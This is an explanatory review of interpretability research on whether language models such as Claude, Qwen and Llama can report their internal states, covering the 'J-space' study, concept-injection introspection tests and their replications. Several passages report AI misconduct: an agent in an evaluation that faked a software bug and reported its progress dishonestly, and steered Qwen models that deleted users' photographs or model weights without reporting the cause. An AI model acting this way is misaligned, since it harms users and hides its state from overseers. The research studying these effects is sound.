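The J-space also seems to help a model avoid saying something. The researchers gave Claude 63 descriptions that implied a concept, such as a trip with croissants and the Louvre, and asked it to name either the implied country or a different one. Removing "France" from the first part of the middle layers hardly affected Claude's ability to name it. But when Claude was supposed to name another country, the removal made it say "France" about five times as often, so in this case it apparently needed access to the word to withhold it.

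In another test, Claude still wrote fluently about its own stream of consciousness when part of the J-space was suppressed, but its language became more detached and mechanical. The same happened when it described the experience of an imagined person, such as someone opening a letter. The J-space evidently supports less detached writing about experience, but the result does not show that Claude's descriptions of itself draw on any experience of its own.

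### Comparison with the human workspace

Dehaene and Naccache, two of the outside researchers Anthropic invited to comment before publication, call the study a landmark in consciousness research. They compare the J-space with the human workspace: its contents can be reported, take up limited room, serve many different tasks, and matter more for deliberate reasoning than for routine processing. This arrangement emerged during training without Anthropic designing it.

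Their first draft objected that the study had not demonstrated ignition, the sudden all-or-nothing entry of information into the workspace. Anthropic's researchers then ran a new experiment, in which they replaced a country's name with a blend of two countries,

(1 − *α*)*e*(B) + *αe*(A),

where *e*(A) and *e*(B) are the model's initial vectors for the two names. They gradually raised *α* from 0 to 1. In early layers, the activation changed smoothly with the blend. From about 38% of the way through the network, it stayed close to one country and then switched abruptly to the other. When the blend was most ambiguous, the model settled on one country in some sentences and on the other in the rest.

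The abrupt switch resembles ignition in the brain, but ignition also concerns whether a weak stimulus enters the global workspace at all, which Dehaene and Naccache had suggested testing with images of different contrast. A blend of two countries can't test this because it always contains a strong signal for something. The switch also occurred outside the J-space, although somewhat later and less sharply, so it may be a general feature of how the network resolves ambiguous input.

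They had also thought that 25 active concepts was a lot for a workspace, since people can hold only about three or four items in working memory. Further tests suggested that the number of separate ideas is smaller. As Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were in the J-space at once across all the middle layers, and one or two in any single layer. When it read a list of animals, the J-space soon contained nearly all 80 animals on the list, including ones it had not yet read. Together, these words apparently expressed a single idea, the category. When the list changed to colours, the animals disappeared within a few words.

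When Claude had to solve a sum while copying text, the answer appeared in the J-space on 95% of trials. When it also had to think of a concept, the rate fell to 72%. The concept and the answer rarely appeared at the same position.

Another difference is that the brain sustains information through loops between regions, whereas a language model computes each token in a single pass through its layers. The model can partly compensate by using many layers and by reading back its own output. The J-space is also a set of directions in units that carry other information, rather than a dedicated group of cells. Dehaene and Naccache add that Claude lacks a body and lasting memories of its conversations, so its sense of self is probably very different from a person's.

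### Whether the method guarantees the result

Gurnee and colleagues chose J-lens vectors for their influence on what the model says, so changing the vectors would be expected to change what it says. The researchers acknowledge that some relationship with speech follows from how they built the lens. They respond that they selected the vectors for this one property and then found others that the selection did not guarantee, such as a role in unspoken reasoning.

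This answer is more convincing for some experiments than for others. In the sports test, the researchers strengthened a direction chosen to promote the word "Rugby" and found that the model was more likely to say it, which is close to circular. The first-letter task is better evidence, and so are the two-hop questions, because the model never says "spider" or "ant" when answering them.

Some evidence comes from methods other than the J-lens. The researchers found the abrupt switch between countries by comparing whole activations. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the J-lens showed 21, 42 and 49 at successive depths. Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability research at Google DeepMind, points out in his invited commentary that a method based on average activations found these steps at the same depths.

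The researchers also tested their account's prediction that, if a model reasons with the same representations it would use to speak, changing what it would say if interrupted should change how it behaves when nobody interrupts. They trained Haiku 4.5 to reflect on ethical principles whenever someone interrupted a task and asked it to. They then tested it without interruptions on tasks in which an agent had faked a software bug and had to report its progress. Its average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the J-lens vectors for words such as "ethical" and "honestly" raised the score to 0.22. Nanda considers this only weak support for the account, because other theories of how language models work could have motivated the same training.

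In another invited commentary, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long apply the worry about circularity to the claim that the J-space is a single workspace. J-lens vectors might influence many parts of the network simply because the lens selects influential vectors. They accept that the model has a set of specially accessible representations, but say it is unproven that these form a unified system. For instance, representations useful for arithmetic and for creative writing might become accessible through unrelated mechanisms. Evidence of shared mechanisms would support the claim of a unified system, and the attention heads that copy J-space content are a candidate for such a mechanism. But the published scores are averages, so each head might carry only part of the J-space.

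Whether a model has a single workspace, where all the information it can report comes together, matters less for report than for theories of consciousness. A model could report many kinds of information without one. But if there is no single workspace, researchers who find that a model can report one kind of information should be more cautious about assuming it can report another.

### Results on other models

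Nanda and two colleagues, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, received a draft of the study and tried to replicate it on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. Their results were mixed:

- Swapping J-lens vectors had a weak effect on verbal reports, in the expected direction.
- Instructions to hold something in mind had moderate success.
- Tests in which the model worked between languages or dealt with typing errors replicated.
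- In two-hop questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the unspoken step.
- Tests of arithmetic and of planning rhymes failed.

Nanda still considers the core claims replicated. He suggests that the two-hop questions were too easy, since they used pairs such as France and Paris that may be closely related inside the model, and that the other failures may come from mistakes in the replication or a less capable model. These explanations are plausible but untested. The two-hop result matters because the Claude experiments relied on the opposite pattern, in which swapping the step worked earlier than swapping the answer. For now, the evidence that J-space words carry unspoken steps of reasoning is much stronger for Claude than for Qwen.

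The Gemma example in *J-Space* shows that the lens can find an unspoken step in a much smaller model. But *J-Space* did not test whether changing the word for that step would change Gemma's answer.

### Concepts without a word of their own

The J-lens has one vector per token, so it can directly name only concepts that are single tokens. "Blackmail" appeared in Claude as "black", and "photosynthesis" as "phot". The lens also lists words without showing how they relate, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" might belong to one thought or to three.

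Gurnee and colleagues tried to extend the method with a *template lens*. They had Claude write passages for which a given word would be the natural next word, then averaged the activations at the end of each passage. Comparing these averages across about 12,700 words gave them a vector for each word, including words with several tokens. Swapping the vector for "Tchaikovsky" with the one for "Beethoven" changed Claude's answer about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German, but swapping the vectors for the names' first tokens did not. The template lens sometimes showed the final answer too early and missed the steps before it.

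A concept's absence from the J-lens is weak evidence that the model cannot report it. The model may be able to express the concept in several tokens, or the lens may have misread the activation.

The model's vocabulary also limits what the lens can show. Qwen's vocabulary includes single Chinese tokens for whole phrases, such as "what does it mean". Nanda and his colleagues found these tokens in the J-lens when Qwen processed puns, lines of poetry and other ambiguous text. Steering the model away from them made it less likely to recognise a pun or continue a rhyme, but just removing them had little effect. Nanda suspects that models with mostly English vocabularies have similar representations, which the lens misses because no single token names them.

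## Planting a known state in a language model and asking about it

When Anthropic's researchers planted "lightning" in Claude's activations, they wrote Claude's claim to have detected a thought, so Claude only had to name it. In late 2025, one of those researchers, Jack Lindsey, had already run a harder test of whether a model notices a planted concept without that help. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes his experiments. Over the following year, other researchers repeated them and looked for simpler explanations of the results.

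### Why conversation is not enough

A language model that writes "I am thinking about the sea" may be describing its activations or imitating the many people who have written such sentences. Asking more questions won't show which it is doing, because each new answer could also be an imitation.

An experimenter who adds a concept to the model's activations knows the right answer in advance. If she picks the concept at random and always uses the same prompt, nothing in the text reveals whether she has added anything or what it was. If the model answers correctly before it has written anything that could give the concept away, it must be using its altered activations.

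Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) likens the technique to neurosurgery, and Penfield's stimulation of awake patients' brains is probably the closest human parallel. But Penfield relied on his patients to tell him what an electrode had made them experience. A researcher who injects "bread" into a model already knows what the pattern represents, though only roughly, because it is an average difference between activations and may carry more than one concept.

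### How the injection test works

Lindsey made vectors for 50 randomly chosen words by the method that the J-space study later used. He took the model's activations just before it replied to a prompt such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words:

*v*(bread) = *h*(bread) − average *h*(other words).

The subtraction removes what all the prompts have in common, such as being requests for information.

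In the test, Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into it and would do so on some trials. He then asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what it was about. He added the vector at one layer, from just before the question through the model's reply. Claude Opus 4.1 did best when he added the vector about two-thirds of the way through its layers.

He had another Claude model grade the replies. A reply passed only if it

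- said that there was an injected thought,
- named the right concept,
- claimed to detect the thought before mentioning the concept, and
- was coherent.

The rule about order excludes cases in which the model infers the injection from words it has already written. In one such case, Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything, began to describe its state as "my typical amphitheaters", remarked that this was odd, and then correctly reported the injection.

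At the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 passed about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. If its true false-alarm rate were 3%, it would get through 100 such trials without a false alarm only about 5% of the time, so the true rate is probably below 3%. The 20% figure may be slightly too high, since Lindsey picked the best of many combinations of layer and strength. But Opus 4.1 had some success with every category of concept he tried, and did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal".

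Failures were more common than successes, and the kind of failure depended on the strength of the injection. The model usually did not report a weak injection, while one that was too strong made the concept take over the reply. For example, injecting "vegetables" produced "fruits and vegetables are good for me". Sometimes the model denied the injection while showing its effects, as in "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

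Even a reply that passed could include made-up details. After an injection of "constellations", Opus 4.1 said that it sensed Orion and the Big Dipper. The experiment can confirm that the model detected the injection and identified the general concept, but not details like these or the model's remarks about how the thought felt.

How developers train a model affects its answers. Models trained only to predict text often claimed to detect injected thoughts when there were none, and none of these models named injected concepts more often than it raised false alarms. Some versions of Claude that Anthropic had trained not to refuse requests also raised many false alarms. Models may differ in their response criterion as well as in what they can detect. In *Latent Introspection*, Kulveit (2026) found signs of detection inside a Qwen model even as it denied any injection.

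The prompt also affects the results. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", without explaining the experiment, Opus 4.1 said yes in 20% of trials with no injection and 42% of trials with one. Only two of the 50 replies in the injection trials suggested that it had recognised the concept. Its clean record in the main test therefore applies to the question used there, not to its self-reports in general.

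### A planted word that the model accepts as its own

Another of Lindsey's experiments used *prefilling*, in which a user writes part of the model's reply, and did not ask the model to introspect. He showed Opus 4.1 a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and filled in an unrelated answer such as "bread". When he then asked whether the model had meant to say that, Opus 4.1 normally said it was an accident.

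He then repeated the conversation with the "bread" vector added to the model's activations while it read the sentence, before the prefilled answer. Opus 4.1 often said that it had meant to say "bread" and made up a reason why the word had come to mind. In one case the reason was so strange that the model changed its answer and called the word a mistake.

Two controls, run on 50 pairs of sentences and words, are evidence against general disruption as the explanation. Injecting an unrelated concept did not have the same effect, and neither did injecting "bread" after the prefilled answer, while the model read the question about whether it had meant to say the word. The effect depended on the model's state before the word appeared. The text was the same in every condition, so a reader of the conversation could not have predicted the change.

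It is less clear what information the model uses. It may retrieve a stored intention to say "bread", or it may recompute what it would have said after that sentence, using the sentence's activations, which now contain "bread". In either case, the claim "I meant to say it" depends on an internal state. Lindsey acknowledges a range of possibilities between rereading the raw input and recalling an intention.

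The made-up reason resembles the explanations in the choice-blindness experiments, where people defended choosing photographs they had rejected. Here, though, the experimenter had changed the model's state to match the answer, so the model's claim that it intended the answer was grounded in that state, even though it made up the reason.

This effect was strongest when Lindsey injected the concept slightly over halfway through the layers. Injecting it at the layer that worked best in the detection test had no effect. A model that can do one of these tasks may therefore be unable to do the other, so success at either is poor evidence of a general ability to introspect.

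### A push towards "yes"

An injected vector alters what all the later layers compute, so it might make a model more likely to say "yes" to anything. Lindsey tested this by injecting the same vectors while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions that it normally answers with "no". The model did not say "yes" more often, even when very strong injections made its answers incoherent.

He also considered whether the vector just makes the model more likely to mention bread, and claiming to detect a thought about bread is one way to do that. He changed the prompt to tell the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, so it could mention bread whether or not it claimed to detect a thought. Opus 4.1 still reported the injection in 9 of 50 trials, close to its usual rate.

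A much smaller model failed the first of these checks. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, injected concepts into Llama 3.1 8B while it read a sentence, then asked whether it had detected a thought there. They compared the scores that the model gave to "YES" and "NO" as its next word. Without an injection, "NO" was ahead by 3.96. A strong injection at the first layer cut the lead by 3.19 on average, to 0.77. Considering only those two answers, the probability of "YES" rose from

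1 / (1 + *e*^3.96) = 2% to 1 / (1 + *e*^0.77) = 32%.

After a correction for the model's usual preference for "NO", this looked like an accuracy of 97.3%.

The researchers then made the same injections and asked questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The strong injection raised the score of "YES" relative to "NO" by 3.22, slightly more than it had for the question about injected thoughts. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the shifts for the two kinds of question had a correlation of 0.999. The apparent detection in this model was therefore entirely due to the injection making "yes" more likely.

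In 2026, *Introspection or entropy?* applied a similar test to open models. It compared how injection affected answers to the introspection question with how it affected answers to unrelated factual questions, and concluded that current open models do not meet Lindsey's criteria of internality and metacognitive representation.

Larger open models show a narrower bias, which unrelated questions, such as ones about breathing underwater, would miss. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald repeated Lindsey's test on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They found little sign of a general bias towards "yes", so they tried questions more like the original. For example, they injected a concept into Qwen and asked whether *another* model had received an injected thought. At many injection layers, Qwen said "yes" about the other model as often as about itself.

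The researchers then focused on layers where Qwen made this mistake less often. In 29% of trials at one such setting, it still said that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16% it said that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It claimed to detect thoughts injected into itself more often than it made either of these false claims. So the bias explains only some of the claimed detections at these layers, but the raw rate still overstates how often Qwen detects injected thoughts.

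Lindsey's control questions had nothing to do with injected thoughts, so they do not rule out the same narrow bias in Claude. Asking Claude about injections into another model would be a better control.

### An anomaly with a guessed name

Lindsey's 20% combines two achievements, noticing an injection and naming it. Lederman and Mahowald scored them separately, using 821 concepts and excluding incoherent replies.

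| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms without injection | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| Claimed to detect a thought (range across layers) | 3.6–53.9% | 4.3–31.7% |
| Named the right concept (range across layers) | 1.3–13.9% | 0.7–12.9% |
| Share of wrong names that were "apple" | 74.8% | 21.3% |

Both models often detected an injection but named the wrong concept. Their wrong answers were mostly common, concrete and pleasant things, and this was true of Qwen even when answers of "apple" were excluded. If the models had detected some of the content, their mistakes should have been near misses, such as "violin" for "trumpets".

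Lederman and Mahowald propose that the models detect only that something is unusual. The injected vector is still active while the model writes its reply and pushes the model towards words related to the concept. If the push is strong enough, the model names the right concept; otherwise, it names a default. On this account, a model that names the concept correctly is like one that says "I am thinking about love" because it has a planted tendency to say "love".

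"Apple" seems to be a default word for Qwen, which gives it a probability of 97% when asked to name a word. But when the model received the injection prompt without an injection, the probability of "apple" never exceeded 0.014% at any layer.

The proposal predicts that an experimenter could change naming without changing detection as much. In one test, the researchers replaced the model's opening "Ok" with the concept itself, such as "Bread". This raised correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points in Qwen and detection by up to 11.4. The result only modestly supports the proposal, because almost any theory would predict that showing a model the answer helps the model name it. More interestingly, the stray word caused no false alarms when nothing was injected, which suggests that the models were not basing their claims of detection on odd text in the conversation.

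In a more informative test, the injection stopped at the end of the prompt, so nothing pushed the model towards the concept as it replied. Qwen then named the concept much less often but detected the injection about as often. In another experiment, its wrong guesses came earlier in the reply than its correct ones, as expected if the push takes time to have an effect.

Lederman and Mahowald compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's view that people get a real signal that something has happened but invent an account of what it was.

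The evidence for Claude is more mixed. In the J-space study, the researchers injected a concept only during the user's message, and Claude still named it in most trials. So Claude's ability to name a planted thought does not depend entirely on injecting the concept during its reply.

Lindsey's tests with other vectors also show that detection depends on more than the size of the disturbance. Random vectors worked less well than concept vectors of the same length. They had no effect until they were as long as a concept vector at four times the usual strength, and at that length Opus 4.1 detected only 9 in 100. Reversed concept vectors (−*v* instead of *v*) worked about as well as ordinary ones at twice the usual strength. A reversed vector for "bread" has no known meaning, and the words that Opus 4.1 offered for reversed vectors followed no obvious pattern. The model can evidently detect a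 disturbance that it has no good name for, which fits Lederman and Mahowald's account.

### An odd prompt mistaken for an injection

In Lindsey's experiment, "my activations were altered" and "something here is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. Singh and colleagues separated the two claims by adding what they call "gaslight" trials, which used strange text but left the activations unaltered. The prompt on these trials told the model that it was obsessed with some concept and wanted to relate everything to it.

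When the only choices were an injected thought or nothing, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often classified the gaslight trials as injections. The mistake is understandable, because a prompt describing the model as obsessed with bread probably puts "bread" in its activations, and neither answer describes that situation well.

The researchers therefore gave the models a third possible answer, that someone had manipulated the text. Llama performed near chance and leaned towards reporting an injection. Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also failed, although it had largely reproduced Lindsey's result with two choices. Singh and colleagues note that the two-choice test alone would rate Llama 3.1 70B much better at introspection than the Claude model Lindsey tested. They conclude that passing that test is not enough to show introspection.

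Failing the three-way test is not conclusive either. Singh and colleagues accept that a real monitor might represent what a state contains but not where it came from, just as a person can notice a tune running through her head without knowing whether she has just heard it or remembered it. The result undermines the claim that these models detect *interventions*, but it leaves open whether they have some access to the altered state.

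Passing the test would not prove much by itself. A simple rule could detect many injections by flagging unusually long activation vectors, without representing anything about the model's own thinking.

Lindsey had tested for a related confusion, whether Claude would mistake an injected concept for part of the text. He injected a concept while the model read an unrelated sentence, then asked it either to say what word it was thinking about or to repeat the sentence. At medium injection strengths, Opus 4.1 could often do both. All nine standard Claude models he tested did clearly better than chance, so the injection had not simply overwritten the sentence.

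This is a weaker test than the three-way choice because each question told Claude whether to report a thought or the text, so Claude never had to decide which of the two a concept came from. The result was also fragile. Opus 4.1 did much worse when Lindsey removed the words "Answer immediately" from the prompt.

### Finding the altered sentence

A general bias towards answering "yes" cannot help a model that has to choose between sentences. Hahami and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B ten short sentences, injected a concept while it read one of them, and asked which sentence had the injected thought. Each sentence took its turn as the altered one, so the model could not succeed by always choosing the same sentence. At the best setting, it was right 88% of the time, compared with 10% by guessing.

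The researchers also injected a concept into two sentences at different strengths and asked which injection was stronger. They then swapped the strengths and asked again, so that a preference for the first or second sentence would cancel out. The model answered correctly up to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and it generally did better when the strengths differed more.

These results are striking because the same small model's "yes" answers meant nothing. The model had information about the injection that the yes-or-no question did not bring out, much as a cautious observer can have information that they do not report but that a forced choice brings out.

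The model did better than chance only when the concept was injected in the first few of its 32 layers. When Hahami and colleagues injected a concept at layer 2 in a version with five sentences, every attention head in the next layer attended most strongly to the altered sentence. The model needed many more layers to convert this into an answer. Reading its activations with the logit lens gave the right sentence 28% of the time at layer 4, 60% at layer 12 and 72% at layer 20. The injected pattern faded over the same layers. The researchers think a late injection leaves too few layers to produce the answer.

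Detecting an early injection is weaker evidence of introspection, because activations in a model's first layers encode little more than the words themselves, and altering them is rather like altering the text. The model may have picked out a sentence that read strangely, in which case localisation does not distinguish a changed state from a changed input. Claude's detection worked best two-thirds of the way through its layers, which makes this explanation less likely for Claude but also means that the Llama results are weak evidence about Claude.

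If an injection makes attention heads attend to one sentence, it might make that sentence's number a more likely answer to any question about the list. Asking an unrelated question, such as which sentence mentions an animal, would test for this, just as the question about breathing underwater tested for a push towards "yes". The same objection applies to comparing strengths, because a stronger injection might simply draw more attention.

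Hahami and colleagues suggest that the model relies on general-purpose attention and has no special machinery for introspection. A localisation test therefore shows that information about the altered state reaches the model's answer, but not whether the model represents that information as being about itself.

Larger models may be better at this. A comment on *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* describes a similar test with five sentences, in which accuracy rose with model size.

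Small models can also learn the original task. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) trained a model with 7 billion weights, which had detected only 1.2% of injections, to detect and name concepts reliably, even when the injection lasted a single token. Singh and colleagues exclude models trained this way from their own tests, because the training may create a mechanism for that one task instead of revealing an ability the model already had.

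### What outsiders can check

By the end of 2026, researchers had tested different models with different prompts, layers and injection strengths, which made their results hard to compare. *LLM Introspection* (Shiller, 4 December 2026) reran the existing designs on a wide range of models for Eleos AI, a non-profit that studies whether AI systems might have interests that matter morally. It also examined whether models deny having injected thoughts because they see themselves as AI systems without mental states. Such denials could hide an ability to detect injections.

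Shiller describes the overall picture as "fairly messy". Explanations without introspection account for much of what the open models do, and Shiller concludes that these explanations generally weaken the case that language models introspect. This conclusion rests partly on the assumption that we should not expect current training methods to produce introspection. A reader who thought training was likely to produce it could see the same mixed results as a sign of a real but unreliable ability.

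Outside researchers cannot run this kind of experiment on the most promising models, because it requires altering a model's activations while it runs, and companies such as Anthropic do not release the weights. Singh and colleagues therefore could not repeat Lindsey's experiment on Claude. Shiller argues that, since simpler explanations account for much of what is seen in open models, researchers inside the companies now have to show that their own models are different.

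For open models, the evidence supports only a weaker claim of detection. Some large open models respond to an injection in ways that a general or narrow bias towards "yes" does not fully explain, but they have not been shown to distinguish an injection from an odd prompt. Opus 4.1 passed a stricter test than most of them, with no false alarms and no general push towards "yes", but it has not been given the questions about another model or the choice between altered text and altered activations.

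The claim that models can identify an injected thought is weaker. In Qwen, most correct names seem to come from the injection continuing to influence the reply. The best evidence that a model can name the thought without this influence is Claude's success when the injection ended before the reply. But in that experiment, the researchers had already told Claude, in words written as if Claude had said them, that there was a thought to name. Anthropic could combine the two designs by stopping the injection before the reply and leaving Claude to decide whether there had been one.

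## States that language models act on without reporting

A language model that denies having an injected thought may still have information about the injection. Researchers have found such information in open models even when the models denied having an injected thought.

### A "no" with a detection signal behind it

Theia Pearson-Vogel, Jan Kulveit and two colleagues injected concepts such as "love" and "programming" into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by altering its activations during a fixed opening exchange. They then ended the injection and asked whether the model detected an injected thought, so any effect on the answer could come only from what the model had stored while processing the opening. The researchers measured the probability of "yes" from the model's output scores rather than collecting replies.

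On average, this probability was 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one, so the replies gave almost no sign of the injection. However, the logit lens showed a strong preference for "yes" inside the model after an injection. This preference emerged around layer 48 of 64, peaked near 100% around layers 58 to 62, and dropped sharply in the last two or three layers.

The researchers then added a document to the prompt that explained how a model could draw on its earlier internal states and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability of "yes" after an injection rose to 39.9%, while the false-alarm rate rose only to 0.8%.

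The document might simply have lowered the model's response criterion. If so, the sensitivity implied by the two rates should have stayed the same:

| | "Yes" after injection | "Yes" without injection | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| No document | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.13 |
| With document | 39.9% | 0.8% | 2.15 |

With *d′* fixed at 0.13, a criterion low enough to give 0.8% false alarms would give only 1.1% hits. To reach 39.9% hits, the model would have to produce about 35% false alarms. These rates are average probabilities rather than counts of answers, but the conclusion doesn't depend on assuming bell curves. The document multiplied the odds of a false alarm by about four. Multiplying the odds of a hit by four would have raised the hit rate from 0.3% to only about 1.2%.

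A lower criterion therefore cannot explain the change, so more information about the injection must have reached the answer. The late drop suggests where the model had been losing that information, but Kulveit and colleagues did not alter the last layers to find out what causes the drop.

The signal also contained some information about which concept the researchers had injected. They gave the model a shuffled, numbered list of nine concepts and used the logit lens to read its choice at layer 62. The choice carried 0.61 bits about the injected concept without the document and 1.05 bits with it, out of a possible 3.17. With the document, the readout was correct more than 95% of the time when the concept was "programming" or "truth", but it also tended to pick those two when a different concept had been injected. It almost never identified "cats" or "bread".

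Injections barely affected answers to plain factual questions. They had a larger effect on answers to questions the model tends to get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. In several conditions, this effect was larger than the effect on answers to the question about injected thoughts. Some of the model's "yes" answers may therefore reflect uncertainty. This is less of a problem for the result with the informative document, where answers to the question about injected thoughts shifted most.

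The highest average of the hit rate and the correct-denial rate, 84%, came when the researchers asked vaguely whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" and replaced the informative document with a page of meaningless Latin filler. In Llama 3.3 70B, the informative document lowered the same average from 75.2% to 37.9% and raised false alarms to 97%. These figures imply that Llama said "yes" in about 73% of cases after an injection, less often than without one. A prompt that brings out hidden information in one model can lead another to claim detection whether or not there was an injection, so researchers need to measure false alarms for every model and prompt they use.

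### Where the default "no" comes from

Kulveit and colleagues suggest that training may have taught the model to deny unusual abilities, but did not test this. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced the denial inside Gemma 3 27B using *transcoders*, separate networks that break part of a model's computation into features researchers can study individually.

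The later layers contain *gate* features, which push the model towards answering "No" and are most active when there is no injection. Earlier layers contain *evidence carriers*, which become more active as an injection gets stronger and suppress the gates. Hundreds of thousands of carriers each have a small effect. Some are specific to a topic, such as one for geological terms that responds to an injection of "granite", while others respond to several unrelated concepts.

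The model thus answers "no" unless enough evidence switches the gates off. When the researchers injected a concept but held 200 gates at their normal levels, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' levels from an injected run into a run without an injection, the model claimed to detect a thought up to 25.1% of the time.

Holding the gates at their normal levels did much less to stop the model from naming the concept. When the researchers wrote the claim of detection for it, the model named the concept 46.2% of the time with the gates held and 57.7% of the time with the gates free to change. So a model may deny an injection while it still has much of the information needed to name the concept.

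The evidence only partly supports the view that a model can detect injections from the start and that training it as an assistant hides the ability. Before assistant training, Gemma claimed to detect a thought about as often without an injection (42.3%) as with one. In OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers have released copies from each stage of training, the ability to detect injections first appeared after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Training a model only to imitate the better answers did not produce it. Preference training seems to give a model both its default answer of "no" when asked whether it detects a thought and a way to override that default.

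Some of the ability goes unused, however. Weakening Gemma's trained tendency to refuse requests raised detection of a weaker injection from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. Unlike the Qwen result, this one is consistent with a lower criterion alone. The rates after the change imply a *d′* of 1.81. With the same *d′* and a criterion strict enough for 10.8% hits, false alarms would occur only about 0.1% of the time, close to the observed 0%.

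Macar and colleagues also trained a single vector, added to one layer at all times, to make the model report injections accurately. On 100 concepts held out of training, detection rose by 75 percentage points, still with no false alarms. The share of injections that the model both detected and named rose by 55 points. A fixed vector can't encode which new concept a researcher will inject, so the model must already have had most of what it needed to tell the concepts apart.

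In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied what happens just before a model answers. They showed three smaller models ten labelled words and injected a concept into the activations for one word or none. The model had to give the label of the affected word or answer "none". In each model, they found 32 *gate heads* in the middle layers, which influence whether the model reports a change, and one or two *router heads* in a later layer, which influence where it says the change was.

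When the researchers replaced the gate heads' outputs with those from a run without an injection, the model answered "none" much more often, even if the router heads still had outputs from an injected run. In another test, they took the gate heads' outputs from a run with an injection at one word and the router heads' outputs from a run with an injection at another. The models named the router heads' word in 38–40% of trials and the gate heads' word in 3–5%. A model can therefore answer "none" while a late layer still represents the injection's location.

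The two studies attribute the gating to different parts of the network. Macar and colleagues found that attention heads had little effect on detection in Gemma 3 27B. The tasks may explain the difference, since locating one altered word requires carrying information from that word to the end of the prompt, which attention heads do. Zou and colleagues used only concepts that each model had located well in earlier trials, so their circuit may not be typical of injections that are hard to locate.

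### An injected "pain" state that models do not name

In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) studied a direction that changes a model's choices in ways that matter, which injecting a concept like "bread" usually does not. They gave 25 open models sentences about physical injury, grief, humiliation, repeated failure and being forced to act against one's values. They took the average activations for these sentences and subtracted the average for control sentences, which concerned things such as fear, anger and harmless bodily sensations. They then removed the main patterns of variation among the controls. The resulting direction separated sentences about pain from the controls in every model. They call it a pain direction, but the name does not imply that a model feels anything.

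With this direction added, Qwen 2.5 models chose buttons that would delete a user's photographs, another model's weights or their own weights in 51–94% of trials, compared with 0–5% normally. They did so even when the button offered nothing in return, so Tagliabue and colleagues think the direction mainly disrupts harm avoidance and does not make the model seek relief.

*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026) tested whether Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen 2.5 models, with 7 and 32 billion weights, can report being in this state. Ferrara tested each Qwen model with and without an *adapter*, a small set of added weights that Tagliabue and colleagues had trained to stop the model from denying that it has feelings. Each model did 120 neutral tasks with the direction active while it read the task and wrote its answer. In a new turn, Ferrara asked what had changed and offered five options: pain,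 sadness, fear, a push with no emotional content, or nothing.

Four controls help to interpret the answers:

| Control | What the experimenter does | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Sham | Adds nothing | Whether the model would give the same answer anyway |
| Matched disruption | Adds a random direction, scaled to change the next-word probabilities as much as the pain direction does | Whether the model notices only a general disturbance |
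| Text-only | Shows the model its altered answer with no direction active | Whether its own words reveal the state |
| Trained reporter | Trains an adapter to name the state when the text is identical in every condition | Whether the internal state contains enough information for a correct report |

The models hardly ever named pain. Ferrara tested the two smaller models, including the 7-billion-weight Qwen with its adapter, using three wordings at four strengths, for 36 combinations in all. In 35 of these, no trial produced a report of pain, and zero reports in 120 trials makes a true rate above 2.5% unlikely. In the other combination, Llama named pain in 4 of 120 trials, but also in 3 of the 120 text-only trials. All 17,640 reports from the larger Qwen without its adapter were that nothing had changed.

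But the information was still in the activations just before the report. A probe at that point distinguished pain from sadness with 98–100% accuracy, compared with 58–77% when the model had only its altered text. After training on 80 tasks, the reporter correctly named pain, sadness and fear on all 40 held-out test tasks.

The adapter that discourages denials can make a model more likely to report something without making its reports more accurate. Under one wording, it replaced the smaller Qwen's default answer with another default, "a pattern with no emotional character", which the model gave in 90–96% of trials. The model gave this answer just as often in sham trials, and it never named pain.

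A model might be more able to report the state while it is active, so Ferrara kept the direction on during the question and the answer. At about the strength Tagliabue and colleagues used, no configuration named pain in more than 1.9% of reports. At a higher strength, Llama named it in 37.8%. But Llama, in the same state, also named pain in 38.3% of cases when it judged the tone of a neutral passage written by someone else. Its "self-reports" therefore probably reflected the direction's effect on whatever it wrote.

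When an unaltered model read the answers written at this higher strength as if someone else had written them, it identified pain in 15–79% of them, depending on the configuration. So an outsider could often recognise the state from the text when the model itself did not report it, which is the opposite of privileged access.

### What the pain experiment does and does not establish

The pain direction strongly affected the models' choices. When Qwen 32B had to choose between deleting the user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, it never deleted the photographs in sham trials. It deleted them in 80% of trials with the pain direction (83% with the adapter) and in 29% with a sadness direction of the same length (16% with the adapter).

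This difference between pain and sadness depends on the alternative. When the other option was a switch connected to nothing, Qwen 32B without its adapter deleted the photographs in 56% of trials under either direction. In a version where the harmful button was described as bringing relief, the model deleted the user's files in 67% of trials when that button came first and in 9% when it came second, so part of the effect is a bias towards the first option. None of the 1,212 reports the model gave after its choices in this version mentioned pain, including the 373 that followed a harmful choice.

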